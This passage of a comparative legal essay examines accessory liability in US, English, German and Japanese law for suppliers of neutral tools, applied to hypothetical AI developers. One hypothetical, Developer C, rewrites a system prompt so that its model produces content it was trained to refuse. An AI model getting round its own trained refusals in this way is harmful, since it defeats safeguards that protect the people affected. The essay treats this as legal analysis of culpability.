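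Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with the limit. She argued that intention can also follow from knowledge if the knowledge is specific and nearly certain. A person who hands someone a gun, certain that he will shoot a victim with it, may have intentionally aided the shooting without wanting it. Cox would not be liable on her approach because it did not know who the infringers were. A notice identified only a connection, which a household, a hospital or a whole university might share.

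How much these cases help a criminal defendant is debatable. Hand thought that criminal liability was narrower than civil liability, so a company that owes no damages should hardly be convicted. That reasoning fits *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, which interpret the general idea of aiding and abetting. *Cox* is a weaker precedent because Justice Thomas relied partly on Congress never having written secondary liability into the Copyright Act, whereas it did write such liability into the criminal code. Sotomayor's opinion, which starts from the general law of aiding and abetting, may therefore be the better guide for a criminal court, even though only one other justice joined it.

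### Backpage, FedEx and Tornado Cash

Prosecutors have tried several times to convict companies or their managers over services that criminals used. In 2018, federal prosecutors charged seven people over Backpage, a classified advertising website that carried a great many advertisements for prostitution. The main charge was under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate the unlawful activity. The charge treated the managers as principals, but the mental state it required resembles the one for accessories.

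The indictment alleged much more than knowledge. According to Just Security's guide, Backpage staff allegedly removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, coached customers in wording that would pass moderation, and limited the number of reports sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. When a competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win its customers. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. In 2023 a jury convicted three others, including the co-founder Michael Lacey.

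Despite this evidence, the jury convicted Lacey on only one money-laundering count and could not agree on most of the others. It acquitted two managers who had supervised the moderation of advertisements. Jurors apparently looked for each person's own purpose and did not treat working on the editing as enough to prove it.

In 2014, US prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them based on a questionnaire, without a valid prescription. Officials and Congress had warned FedEx repeatedly, and it allegedly kept shipping for some pharmacies even after the police had arrested their owners. Its competitor UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days in. It gave no reason, but Judge Charles Breyer had just asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly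 and had never told it to stop. He had also doubted that the prosecutors could prove intent.

The government's abandoned case against FedEx sets no precedent. Still, FedEx had received warnings much as Direct Sales had, and the difference seems to lie in what each company did for the criminals. Direct Sales pushed large orders on a doctor who could not have had enough patients to use them, while FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels as it carried everyone else's. Just Security's guide finds three relevant differences between FedEx and Backpage: how specific the help was, whether criminals got something that honest customers did not, and whether the company shaped its business around them. The second is likely to be the most useful in defending the provider of a general chatbot. The chatbot gives every user an individual answer, but the company applies the same model and rules to all of them,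 so its lawyers can argue that no criminal received special treatment.

The newest case concerns Tornado Cash, a software service that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. Prosecutors said that criminals had laundered more than a billion dollars through it. The verdict form in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025) lists three conspiracy counts against Storm, a co-founder: money laundering, operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and violating sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the unlicensed business count and could not agree on the other two. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group for decentralised finance.

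The offence in the second count does not always require a missing licence, despite its name. One version covers anyone who transmits money he knows comes from a crime, and the prosecutors relied on it at trial. Storm's only conviction so far was therefore for an offence that Congress had defined by knowledge, which fits the general pattern. But a hung jury gives no reasons, and the jurors may have disagreed about something else.

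Storm's lawyers have since sent the *Cox* judgment to the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, as a reason to dismiss the case. According to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), the prosecutors called the judgment "inapposite". They said Cox had discouraged infringement, whereas Storm told victims he had little control over a system he and his partners had changed more than 250 times. They also accused him of discussing workable safeguards and rejecting them.

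The accusation about safeguards is the weaker of the two, because Justice Thomas held that knowing about misuse and failing to prevent it isn't enough. The alleged lies to victims are better evidence of what Storm wanted. In his favour, he had added a screening tool to the Tornado Cash website, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla moved the retrial on the two open counts to 26 April 2027, with Storm's motion for acquittal still pending.

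Weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that prosecutors should pursue the third party who misused the tool. He described the law as technology neutral, so the same approach presumably applies to AI.

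The speech protects only developers who have no criminal intent, and they were not guilty anyway. Galeotti added that other charges might be appropriate where intent is present, and Bitcoin Magazine's Frank Corva concluded that the department would still have prosecuted Storm. Corva also thought that much of the evidence of intent in such cases consisted of remarks, some of them apparently jokes, that developers had made about criminals using their software. The founders of Samourai Wallet, a similar service, had invited Russian oligarchs to use it to evade sanctions. They pleaded guilty and received sentences of five and four years. Prosecutors could also use an AI developer's chat messages and social media posts as evidence of intent, including an engineer's joke about fraudsters liking the new model.

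### Intention to assist in England

In English law, an accessory must intend to help the principal but need not want the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver that his load of coal was several tons over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket that allowed him to leave. The High Court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence, although neither the Board nor its operator gained anything from the overloading.

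Mr Justice Devlin explained that indifference is no defence. A man who sells a gun for use in a murder may care only about his profit and still be an accessory. He added that if the coal had already belonged to the buyer, the operator would not have become an accessory by handing it over. The timing mattered because the operator learned of the offence while he could still refuse to complete the sale.

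The supplier must have fairly specific knowledge of the crime. In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the accused had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that thieves used six weeks later on a bank in London. He said he had suspected something illegal, perhaps the breaking up of stolen goods. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that such a suspicion would not be enough, but that it was enough to know the thieves planned a crime of the type they committed, even without knowing which bank or which day.

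The House of Lords seemed to take a narrower view of intention in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to prescribe contraceptives to girls under sixteen without telling their parents. She argued that a doctor who did this would be helping a man commit the offence of having sex with such a girl. The majority disagreed, since a doctor who honestly judges the treatment necessary for the girl's health does not have a guilty mind.

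This is difficult to reconcile with the Coal Board case, because the doctor may know what will happen just as well as the weighbridge operator did. Perhaps the judges were allowing a defence for people who choose the lesser harm, and placed it under intention because no such defence was readily available. *Gillick* would be harder for a developer to use, even one who argued that a general model does more good than harm. The doctor was protecting the girl herself, the person the criminal law was meant to protect, but a developer who sells to a fraudster cannot claim to be protecting the fraudster's victims.

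In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abolished a rule that English courts had applied since 1984. Under that rule, a person who joined in one crime and foresaw that his companion might commit a more serious one was guilty of the more serious crime if the companion committed it. Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement from outside a house while his friend Mohammed Hirsi stabbed a man to death inside. The court held that the rule was a mistake, and that a jury may treat foresight as evidence, sometimes strong evidence, of an intention to assist but must still find that intention. At his retrial, a jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

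English law did not adopt a purpose test in *Jogee*. The judges said that a person who supplies a weapon and takes no further interest in what happens could still be an accessory if he intended to help. Lauria would therefore have faced a greater risk of conviction in England than in California, assuming that the ordinary English rules on accessories applied to the charge. Where prosecutors cannot prove an intention to assist, Parliament has created separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, under which a belief that the crime will happen can be enough.

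### Developers A and B

Developer A published a general image model with filters, and a stranger removed the filters and made illegal images. No American prosecutor could show that A wanted this, because A gave the model away, had no stake in the crime, and the model has plenty of lawful uses. A knew that some people would remove the filters, but the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* also knew about misuse in general and could not say who was responsible. The answer would change if A had advertised how easily users could remove the filters, because that would be active encouragement.

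English law is slightly less favourable to A. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, English juries may find that a person intended a result he knew to be virtually certain. If a hundred thousand people download an image model, at least one of them is virtually certain to misuse it, so a prosecutor could argue that A intended to assist. That argument is probably wrong, because in the supplier cases the accused knew that a particular person was planning a crime, whereas any one of A's downloaders is most unlikely to be a criminal. A could also argue that its help was too remote, as *Jogee* allows. As far as I know, only a court could settle the point, and a cautious company lawyer would treat it as open.

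Developer B hosts the chatbot that answered a future gunman's questions about weapons. If no employee saw the conversation before the shooting, B's staff are not accessories in either country. Nobody gains knowledge from a filter's warning that no human read, unless somebody had arranged for the warnings to go unread in order not to know.

The two systems differ if an employee read the conversation, understood that the user was planning to kill people, and left the account open. Under Hand's test she is still not guilty, because she did not want the shooting. Florida, where any case from the state's investigation of OpenAI would be tried, instructs juries to look for a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A prosecutor elsewhere could cite *Lauria* to argue that knowledge alone is enough for a crime as grave as murder. But that opinion comes from one state's intermediate court and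 concerns a conspiracy with customers the defendant had met.

An English prosecutor would compare the employee with the weighbridge operator. She learned of the crime while she could still withhold the service, and she let it continue. But answers that the chatbot gave before she read the conversation do not count against her, because she knew nothing yet, so the prosecutor would need to identify later answers that helped. She may also have only suspected a shooting, since people ask about weapons for novels and out of curiosity, and *Bainbridge* requires more than a suspicion of something illegal. If she lost on both points, she could be convicted of murder as an accessory in England on facts that a Florida judge would probably find insufficient.

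### Does the purpose test protect innovation or reward indifference?

Supporters of the purpose test argue that a supplier who serves millions of people knows that some are criminals, and that if this knowledge were enough for liability, the only safe course would be to stop supplying. The DeFi Education Fund made this argument in a brief supporting Storm, quoted in Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. It warned that a conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. That is an exaggeration, since the prosecutors accuse Storm of much more than publishing code, but the worry is reasonable for someone in A's position, who cannot control a model after releasing it.

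Fleming gave another reason in *Lauria*. He quoted an English textbook on the trouble that would follow if everybody had to become an accuser, and he thought that amateur policing of petty crime did more damage than the crime. Another argument, which applies particularly to hosts, concerns incentives. Under a knowledge test, every conversation that B's reviewers read can become evidence against them, so B is safer if it reads fewer. A purpose test lets B look for misuse without that risk.

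Critics reply that B is then equally free to look and do nothing. Sotomayor made this point in *Cox*. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy, and Cox could drop its warning system altogether. The disconnection figures partly support her, because Cox evidently could cut people off when its own money was at stake. The same objection is more serious in the case of Parker's gun seller, since most people would find it strange if he went free because he was indifferent to the murder.

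The argument for requiring purpose is strongest for Developer A, who has no particular criminal to refuse and could avoid the risk only by not publishing. It is much weaker for Developer B once an employee knows who the user is and what he is planning, because closing one account burdens B very little and does not affect other users. Sotomayor's version, which accepts knowledge in place of desire if it is specific and nearly certain, would separate these two cases without any doctrine of neutral acts. A reviewer who thinks a shooting is likely but is far from sure would still face a hard choice.

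## Everyday and professional help in German law

Indifference to the crime can save a seller from liability under the American purpose test but not in Germany, because an accessory's wishes do not matter under section 27 of the Criminal Code. In its leading judgment on professional help, the BGH (2000) explained that a helper who knows that his help makes the crime easier acts intentionally, even if he tells the principal that he disapproves. He does not have to be certain of the crime, since conditional intent is enough.

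Taken literally, this would make many shopkeepers criminals. In *Gefahrgeneigte Tätigkeiten*, Putzke imagines a shop assistant who sells a bread knife, accepting that the buyer may use it to kill his partner's lover, and a librarian who lends out a book of legal tax tricks, accepting that the reader may go on to illegal ones. If the crimes follow, the assistant and the librarian have both furthered them with conditional intent.

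Most German scholars therefore agree that ordinary work needs some protection. Putzke derives this protection from the constitutional freedom to choose and practise an occupation, and he cites a BGH judgment from the early 1960s about innkeepers. Guests who drink too much often do harm afterwards, and the judges thought that an innkeeper who answered for all of it would become his guests' guardian. As long as a guest was responsible for his actions, the innkeeper did not have to worry about how the guest got home. Scholars disagree mainly about where the protection should end.

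### The test of the Federal Court of Justice

The BGH restated its own position on 16 July 2025 in decision 4 StR 482/24, the construction case. It assesses each case individually and regards no type of act as harmless in itself, because almost any act can serve a crime.

The courts look first at what use the help was to the principal. Help is not punishable if it had a significance of its own outside the crime and would have been useful to him even if he had committed none. The helper has then supported the person, but not directly his crime. The BGH traces this idea back to a 1906 judgment on deliveries of wine to a brothel. A more typical example is a householder who hires a painter, knowing that the painter will not pay tax on his fee. The householder is not an accessory to the tax evasion, because the job would be just as worthwhile to an honest painter. Employees who work on a firm's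 sales, knowing that it will evade the tax on them, are usually not punishable either, unless the whole business exists only to profit from tax evasion.

If the help has no such independent use, the outcome depends on what the helper knows. When the principal aims only to commit a crime and the helper knows this, the help is always punishable, however ordinary it looks. In the BGH's words, it loses its "everyday character" and becomes "solidarity" with the offender. When the helper does not know what the principal will do and merely thinks a crime possible, the help is normally not punishable, unless the risk he saw was so high that, by helping, he took up the cause of a recognisably crime-prone person.

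The helper does not have to want the crime, although "took up the cause" sounds close to the American purpose test. In 2000 the BGH applied the phrase to a man who had tried to talk his customers out of their plans. The court looks at how probable the helper thought the crime was, so for neutral acts it has in effect raised the requirement from conditional intent to something close to knowledge.

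The BGH (2003) extended this protection to acts outside any profession, so a hobbyist who publishes an AI model can rely on it as much as a company can.

### Orders, lodgings and false records

S. C., the businessman behind most of the subcontractors in the construction case, under-reported his workers' wages. He closed each firm after a while to avoid attention and moved its workers and orders to a new one, usually with a front man as director. The accused knew how this worked, and had known about the unpaid social security contributions since 2016 at the latest, when the authorities investigated S. C. He went on hiring the firms from 2018 to 2020. He also rented them lodgings for their workers and put S. C. in touch with his own tax adviser.

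The regional court in Münster held that each of these services made the accused an accessory, and a test based only on knowledge would probably lead to the same result. The BGH disagreed because S. C. really was putting up buildings, and a builder needs orders, beds for his workers and a tax adviser whether or not he pays his contributions. The services therefore remained neutral, even though the accused knew about the crimes and there would have been fewer wages to conceal without his orders.

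He was guilty because he had also given help that an honest subcontractor could not have used. At each change of company, he settled the transfer of the orders with S. C. and brought in the official director only for the formalities. For two years his company listed S. C. as an employee in a job that both men knew did not exist. With his son, he devised a way to pay a new firm for the old firm's work by falsely claiming that the old firm had been its subcontractor. Although the official contracts set fixed prices per unit of work, his company also kept lists of hours worked, disguised as safety records. With these lists, S. C. could bill for the hours of workers he had not properly registered. In the BGH's view, neither helping a man change companies to hide his crimes nor deliberately falsifying records is typical of the building trade.

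The distinction also affected the sentence. The Münster judges had imposed two years and ten months in prison, partly because the accused had placed so many orders and approved so many invoices. The BGH set the sentence aside, since these were ordinary business acts that did not add to his guilt. An AI company could similarly argue that the amount of ordinary service it gave a criminal customer should not count against it, but an employee who granted that customer a single special favour could still be convicted.

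### A bank employee, a camp secretary and a tax lawyer

Small changes can turn a routine service into a special one. From January 1993, German banks had to withhold tax from interest payments. Around that time, several customers of a savings bank asked an employee to move their money anonymously to Luxembourg or Switzerland because they did not intend to declare the interest. He tried to dissuade them, then gave in. A single transfer would have been enough, but he recorded a cash withdrawal followed at once by a cash deposit into the foreign bank's collective account, although the customers never received the money. On the deposit slip, he entered a code word or number instead of a name.

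He took this system over from his bank's partner institution. Banks all over the country had built such systems, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament. His customers evaded DM 116,404 in tax.

The BGH upheld the bank employee's conviction because he had made the transfers untraceable and so had adapted his work to the customers' criminal aim. It did not object to moving money abroad as such. Some customers had told him what they planned. With others he only inferred it and could imagine other, far-fetched reasons for secrecy, but it was enough that he considered tax evasion extremely probable. The judges held it irrelevant to his guilt that he gained nothing personally, that the customers had already made up their minds, and that another bank would presumably have helped them. Technology companies often argue that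 somebody else would have supplied the tool anyway, and in Germany this argument would not help them. The penalty was mild. The regional court had given him only a warning with a suspended fine, and the BGH made him pay the fine of DM 7,500.

Irmgard Furchner was 18 when she became the only shorthand typist in the commandant's office at Stutthof concentration camp, near Danzig, where she worked from June 1943 to April 1945. The BGH (2024) upheld her conviction as an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders, for which she had received a suspended juvenile sentence of two years. She took dictation at the camp just as she had in her previous job at a bank. According to the BGH's press summary, *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024), the judges relied particularly on her positive knowledge of the murders. They found that her work lost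 its everyday character for good because she continued to serve the men who committed them.

Brüning (2025) points out in *Zur Strafbarkeit einer in einem nationalsozialistischen Konzentrationslager beschäftigten Zivilangestellten* that the judges also found that the camp served exclusively criminal ends, so typing for its management had no separate, lawful use. They left open whether any job in a concentration camp could be neutral. The same reasoning would apply, on an incomparably smaller scale, to a technician who looks after the computers of an organisation that does nothing but defraud people.

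On 7 July 2025, the BGH (2025) ruled on the case of a lawyer whose tax opinions had certified cum-ex deals as unobjectionable. These were share trades around the dividend date that allowed a participant to claim back tax that nobody had paid. A Frankfurt court had sentenced the lawyer to three and a half years in prison as an accessory to tax evasion.

The BGH upheld the conviction but held that a lawyer may depart from the prevailing opinion on a disputed question as long as his own view is tenable. Such advice stays within the risk that the law permits. However, he may not knowingly conceal a serious opposing view or start from false or incomplete facts to reach the result his client wants. This lawyer had written that the sellers and the buyer had not coordinated their trades and did not share the profit, although he knew how the business really worked.

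AI developers could try to argue that their work is also a permitted risk. A developer who knowingly misstates what a model can do, so that a customer can deceive the authorities, would resemble the cum-ex lawyer. It is harder to say what a developer's equivalent of a tenable legal opinion would be. German lawyers have statutes that define their task, and judges are trained to assess legal arguments. There is no comparable agreement on what a careful developer has to do before releasing a model.

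### Rival theories

Katharina Beckemper, Bernd Heinrich and some other scholars think that neutral acts deserve no special protection from liability. They would apply the ordinary rules and examine the helper's intent with particular care. This is consistent, since an axe becomes dangerous because of the buyer's plan, not the kind of shop that sells it. But the outcome then depends entirely on the finding of intent, and Putzke, quoting Wolfgang Wohlers, warns that judges can then pass off a value judgement as a finding about what the helper knew.

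A few authors went to the opposite extreme, arguing that bank employees could never be accessories in such cases because the customer alone decides what to put in the tax return. The BGH rejected any general immunity in its 2000 judgment.

Winfried Hassemer, later vice-president of the Federal Constitutional Court, proposed a middle course, the theory of professional adequacy, in *Professionelle Adäquanz* (1995). In his view, normal and socially accepted work that follows the rules of the profession is not criminal, and criminal law applies only when a professional breaks those rules for an unlawful end. Critics object that this treats professionals better than a neighbour who does somebody a favour. The BGH added that the concept alone cannot separate lawful from criminal help. The bank case raises another doubt, because a practice can become normal throughout an industry and still serve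 tax evaders. In AI, the companies themselves also largely determine what normal practice is.

The BGH instead follows the Munich professor Claus Roxin, who asked whether the help has a "criminal reference" (*deliktischer Sinnbezug*). Brüning explains that this reference is missing if the helper supports something lawful that is useful to the principal in itself, even if the principal also exploits it for a crime. It is present if the supported act is lawful but its only point is to make a crime possible, and the helper realises this. For helpers who merely suspect a crime, Roxin relied on a principle of trust, under which people may assume that others will not commit intentional crimes unless those others are recognisably inclined to do so.

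Putzke criticizes the criminal reference with the example of an arsonist who smokes. The seller of a lighter knows that the buyer will use it both for his cigarettes and to burn down a school. Since a lighter is useful to any smoker, the seller would apparently go unpunished. This is a serious objection, and the construction case does not answer it, because S. C. did not use his orders as a tool. They gave him an occasion to cheat, much as a salary gives an employee an occasion to evade tax, whereas the arsonist lights the fire with the lighter. AI models resemble the lighter more than the orders. The BGH would probably hesitate to call a model neutral if the user had committed the crime with it, even if he also used it to write business letters.

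Putzke argues that liability should depend on whether the helper created a danger that the law does not permit. Germany has special rules on selling poisons and weapons but none on selling lighters. Where there is no special rule, he would weigh the interests at stake, including the size of the danger and the helper's awareness of it. Someone who provides infrastructure without individual contact with the offender creates a much smaller danger than someone who adapts a service to the offender's plans. Putzke had an interest in this argument, since he was defending sales staff of a food wholesaler against a charge of helping restaurant owners evade tax, but the distinction is sensible and fits the results the BGH has reached.

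Hajdin, in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, proposes a similar balancing test for companies that trade with people who commit atrocities, weighing the harm done by the help against the social value of human cooperation. A general AI model would often do well under such a test. But a developer cannot know before a trial how a judge will value the benefits, and Putzke himself concedes that case-by-case decisions are unavoidable.

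Günther Jakobs, a Bonn professor, gave the helper's knowledge the least weight. Under his limits on attribution, a person who does something commonplace and harmless does not answer for what somebody else makes of it. A baker who sells a roll is not an accessory to murder, even if he knows that the customer will poison it, because selling rolls has the same social meaning whatever the customer does next. The baker would be liable if he shaped his act to fit the crime, and different rules apply to dangerous goods such as weapons. This theory gives suppliers the most certainty, but most German lawyers reject it because it would let a seller who knows about a planned murder hand over the means. Putzke considers that someone who sells an axe knowing that the buyer will kill his wife with it has clearly helped with the killing.

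### Who is "recognisably crime-prone" in a crowd?

The bank employee dealt with his customers individually and the camp secretary knew her commandant. A developer who publishes a model has no such contact with its users. The BGH's formula refers to a single, recognisably crime-prone person, and it is not obvious how to apply it to many users the developer doesn't know.

As in England, the publisher of a widely downloaded model can be practically certain that somebody will misuse it without having reason to suspect anyone in particular. If one downloader in a thousand is a criminal, the risk in each individual case is only 0.1 per cent. If judges went by the near-certainty that someone will misuse the product, they would have to treat every large manufacturer of kitchen knives as supplying a crime-prone public, and the special rule would protect a small shop but not its supplier.

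The wording of the test supports the lower figure, because the BGH refers to the risk of criminal conduct by the person whom the helper supported. A crowd would therefore be recognisably crime-prone only if so many of its members were criminals that any unknown member was very probably one. Under the "extremely probable" standard from the bank employee's case, that share would have to be well over half. If fraudsters accounted for one in ten uses of a model, that would be a serious social problem, but the publisher would probably not be an accessory.

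Putzke analyses a payments case that the BGH decided on 22 January 2014, which indicates how a court might handle such figures. Callers in Turkey persuaded mostly elderly people in Germany to allow monthly debits of 49 to 59 euros for worthless services connected with prize draws. The accused ran the company that collected the money. He had obtained a written assurance that the contracts were genuine, but so many customers reversed the debits that his compliance department warned him several times. He told the fraudsters by phone that he could see from the figures how badly they were selling, demanded that they work cleanly, and went on collecting. The Berlin regional court fined him as an accessory to attempted fraud.

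The BGH quashed the conviction because the Berlin judges had not established what he could have learned from the figures. They had not stated the rate of reversed debits or compared it with averages he knew. They also had not examined whether the difference was statistically significant, or whether something other than crime could explain it, such as customers changing their minds after pushy but lawful selling.

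The collector knew whom he was working for, so this was not a crowd case, but the same method could be applied to one. A prosecutor would have to show what proportion of a model's users commit crimes with it, compare this with similar models, rule out innocent explanations and prove that the developer knew the figures. For an open-weight model this is close to impossible, because people use it on their own computers. The provider of a hosted model has records, and it learns more as it studies them more closely.

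One remark in the judgment is less favourable to suppliers. The BGH said it could be enough if the collector thought it very probable that at least some of the claims came from fraud. Any large group of users includes some criminals, so a prosecutor might rely on this remark against a developer. But the collector's claims all came from the same clients, who would themselves have been fraudsters if some of the claims were fraudulent. An AI model's honest users have no connection with its dishonest ones, so treating them all as one client would be a considerable stretch.

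A more promising approach for prosecutors is to focus on a smaller, more suspicious group of users. In 2018 the Karlsruhe regional court convicted the operator of a darknet forum of, among other things, aiding illegal arms sales. A young man had found the seller of his pistol there and shot nine people dead in Munich. The operator did not know him, but the forum had a section for weapons, and the people who traded there were much more suspicious than the forum's users as a whole. Similarly, if the publisher of a general image model also offers an add-on that undresses people in photographs, the add-on's users could be recognisably crime-prone even if the model's users are not. Their anonymity would not protect the publisher, since an accessory has to know the essential features of the crime but not its details.

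The BGH has apparently not yet decided how the test applies to software that anyone can download, a question that Japan's Supreme Court faced over the file-sharing program Winny.

### Developers A to D

German judges consider what the help was worth to the principal, so the image model's many lawful uses may not protect Developer A, which published it with filters. The stranger who removed the filters may never have wanted to make anything except illegal images, in which case the download had no other use for him. A therefore has to rely on what it knew. It thought misuse possible but had no information about this person, and presumably only a small share of users make illegal images. That should be enough for an acquittal. The filters also support A's case, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider what such precautions prove about intent. A's position would be worse if it published a second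 version after learning that most people had used the first one for illegal images.

Answers about weapons from the chatbot that Developer B hosts can count as help, because German lawyers recognise advice as a form of help. Hefendehl's lecture notes *Teilnahme (Teil 2)* list instruction in handling weapons as an example. But as long as nobody at B has read the conversation, B is providing infrastructure to mostly harmless users, and none of its staff has the necessary intent.

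Once an employee has read and understood the future gunman's conversation, he is no longer an anonymous user to her. If she is sure that he will attack, or thinks it extremely probable, she cannot defend herself by saying that she did not want him to. German law is stricter here than the American purpose test. Her lawyer could argue that the man also used the chatbot for recipes and letters, so his account, like the builders' lodgings, was useful apart from the crime. This argument is weak for any later answers about weapons, because he had no other use for them.

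She has a better defence if she did nothing. Hefendehl points out that someone who learns of a crime and does not intervene is an accessory only if she had a legal duty to act, and that a court may not get around this requirement by treating her inaction as encouragement. The prosecutor would have to show that keeping the service running for this user was her own act, or that she had a duty to act. Even then, she would probably not be an accessory on Jakobs's theory, because B treats this user like everyone else.

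Developer C is in a similar position to the bank employee. The employee split a simple transfer into two cash transactions so that nobody could trace it, and C rewrote the system prompt so that the model would produce content it had been trained to refuse. Both departed from the normal service to bring about a forbidden result. C's app may also offer harmless conversation, but that doesn't excuse C, just as the real building work didn't excuse the false records. C doesn't need to know its customers by name, because everyone who orders the banned content belongs to the suspicious group. If ordering it is a crime, C is an accessory.

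Developer D would be convicted on all of these theories. D knows that the buyers are fraudsters, who have no obvious use for a model trained on successful scams except fraud. D would be liable even though D takes no share of the proceeds and is indifferent to whether the frauds succeed. Even Hassemer and Jakobs would not protect D, because no honest profession offers such a service and D designed the product for the crime.

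The case becomes difficult if D sells the same people an ordinary writing model, knowing that they run both the fraud and a genuine marketing agency. D's lawyer would cite the construction case and argue that the agency needs such a model anyway, so the sale is neutral despite D's knowledge. The prosecutor would reply that the fraudsters deceive their victims with the model itself, as the arsonist starts the fire with the lighter. An English court would probably convict D, because D knew about the fraud and intended to supply the tool. In Germany the prosecutor seems to have the better argument, but the BGH's formula, read literally, favours D.

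## Software offered to everyone: the Winny case in Japan

A German judge can ask whether a particular customer was recognisably prone to crime, but that question does not fit a program that anyone can download. Japan's Supreme Court ruled on such a program, the file-sharing software Winny, in 2011. Police had arrested its author, Isamu Kaneko, in 2004 after two people used it to distribute games and films illegally. The three courts that heard the case each applied a different test. The Supreme Court's test is probably the closest that any of the five systems comes to a rule for publishers of open-weight models.

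### The program and the charge

According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), Kaneko wanted to find out whether a file-sharing program could be both anonymous and efficient. He began writing Winny in April 2002 and put a trial version on his website five weeks later. The program connected users' computers directly, without a central server, and hid who had first sent a file. He gave it away, collected users' comments and published a series of improved versions. In April 2003 he started on Winny 2, which he meant as the basis for a large bulletin board, but people could still share files with it much as before. A notice on the website told users not to exchange illegal files.

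In September 2003, one user downloaded Winny 2 and used a home computer to offer 25 video games to everyone on the network. Another did the same with two films. Neither had the authors' permission, and the Copyright Act then allowed up to three years in prison or a fine of up to three million yen. Prosecutors charged Kaneko as an accessory to both crimes, although he could not see who had downloaded his program.

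His lawyers argued that an accessory must help a particular person, not the public at large. The trial judges found no such limit in Article 62 of the Penal Code, as Kojima (2008) explains in *ファイル交換ソフト Winny の開発・提供を行った者が著作権法違反幇助罪に問われた事例*, a commentary on the first judgment. Japan's highest court had already held in 1935 that an accessory need not know who will commit the crime. The lawyers also argued that because the Copyright Act has its own penalties for supplying certain copying equipment, Parliament had not wanted to punish other helpers. The judges replied that the code's general rules apply to offences in other statutes unless those statutes exclude them.

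### Three courts and three tests

The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko in December 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The judges accepted that the technology was neutral and that supplying neutral technology should not generally be a crime. They held that liability depended on how people actually used the program, what Kaneko knew about that use, and his attitude when he supplied it. In their view, people widely used file-sharing programs for infringement, Winny had a reputation for keeping infringers safe, and Kaneko knew and accepted this, partly because he hoped that a new business model would emerge. Shimada (2012), in *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case*, points out that the Kyoto judges assumed that copyright covered more than 90 per cent of the files exchanged, whereas the appeal judges put the share of infringing use at about 40 per cent.

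Both sides appealed, the prosecutors because they thought the fine was too low. In October 2009 the Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko. It objected that under the Kyoto test a developer could not know what share of misuse was too much, how to measure that share, or which of his many versions would be the first to make him criminally liable.

Onogami (2010), in *ファイル共有ソフトの提供につき公衆送信権侵害罪の幇助が否定された事例*, quotes the Osaka judges' reasons at length. They noted that Kaneko could not identify the people who downloaded Winny or learn what they did with it, and that each of them decided freely which files to exchange. They also worried that a software maker would remain open to prosecution for as long as anybody misused the software, because the period for prosecuting an accessory starts when the principal's crime ends. They concluded that the maker is an accessory only if he recommends the program on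 the internet for use solely or mainly in unlawful activity.

This resembles the active encouragement that could prove intent in *Cox*, the American case on internet providers. Onogami notes that the point about time limits is weak, because the same thing happens when a single, known buyer waits years before using a tool. Onogami would have upheld the conviction under the ordinary rules on accessories and treated the users' anonymity as a question of intent.

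The prosecutors appealed again, and on 19 December 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one. The majority nevertheless rejected the Osaka test, finding no sufficient reason to require a recommendation in every case, regardless of what the software was like or how people used it. Under that test, somebody could publish a program that almost everyone used for crime, say nothing about its purpose, and go free.

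The majority started from the usual rule that conditional intent is enough for an accessory. Applied to software, it would make a criminal of anyone who foresaw misuse and published anyway. The majority thought that too harsh for several reasons. Users decide for themselves what to do with such a program. Publishing unfinished software free of charge and improving it with users' comments is a rational way to work, development has to be quick, and opinions about a new program may differ widely. To avoid "an excessive chilling effect" on developers, the justices required more than a general possibility of misuse. They recognised two routes to liability:

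- The provider perceives and accepts a specific infringement that somebody is about to commit with the software, and that infringement takes place.
- Given the nature of the software, the way people use it and the way the provider distributes it, it is highly probable that more than an exceptional few of those who obtain it will use it to infringe copyright. The provider perceives and accepts this, and somebody does infringe.

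The official English translation joins the two routes with "and", which would make a conviction almost impossible. The Japanese text and the court's reasoning treat them as alternatives, and Japanese commentators read them that way. For the first route, the translation also refers to "a specific and immediate risk", but the Japanese text refers to a specific infringement that someone is about to commit. The first route is thus the familiar case of the hardware seller who knows about the burglary. In the second route, which was new, the Japanese court kept conditional intent but applied it to users as a whole, whereas the BGH looks at one customer.

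### Forty per cent

The majority found that the objective part of the second route was met. The evidence suggested that some 40 per cent of the files on the Winny network were copyrighted works exchanged without permission, although nobody had accurate figures for September 2003 and estimates of infringement varied with the date and the method of counting. The authorities could not easily detect infringement through Winny, and Kaneko offered the program free of charge, continuously and to anyone. The notice on his website did not change the majority's assessment.

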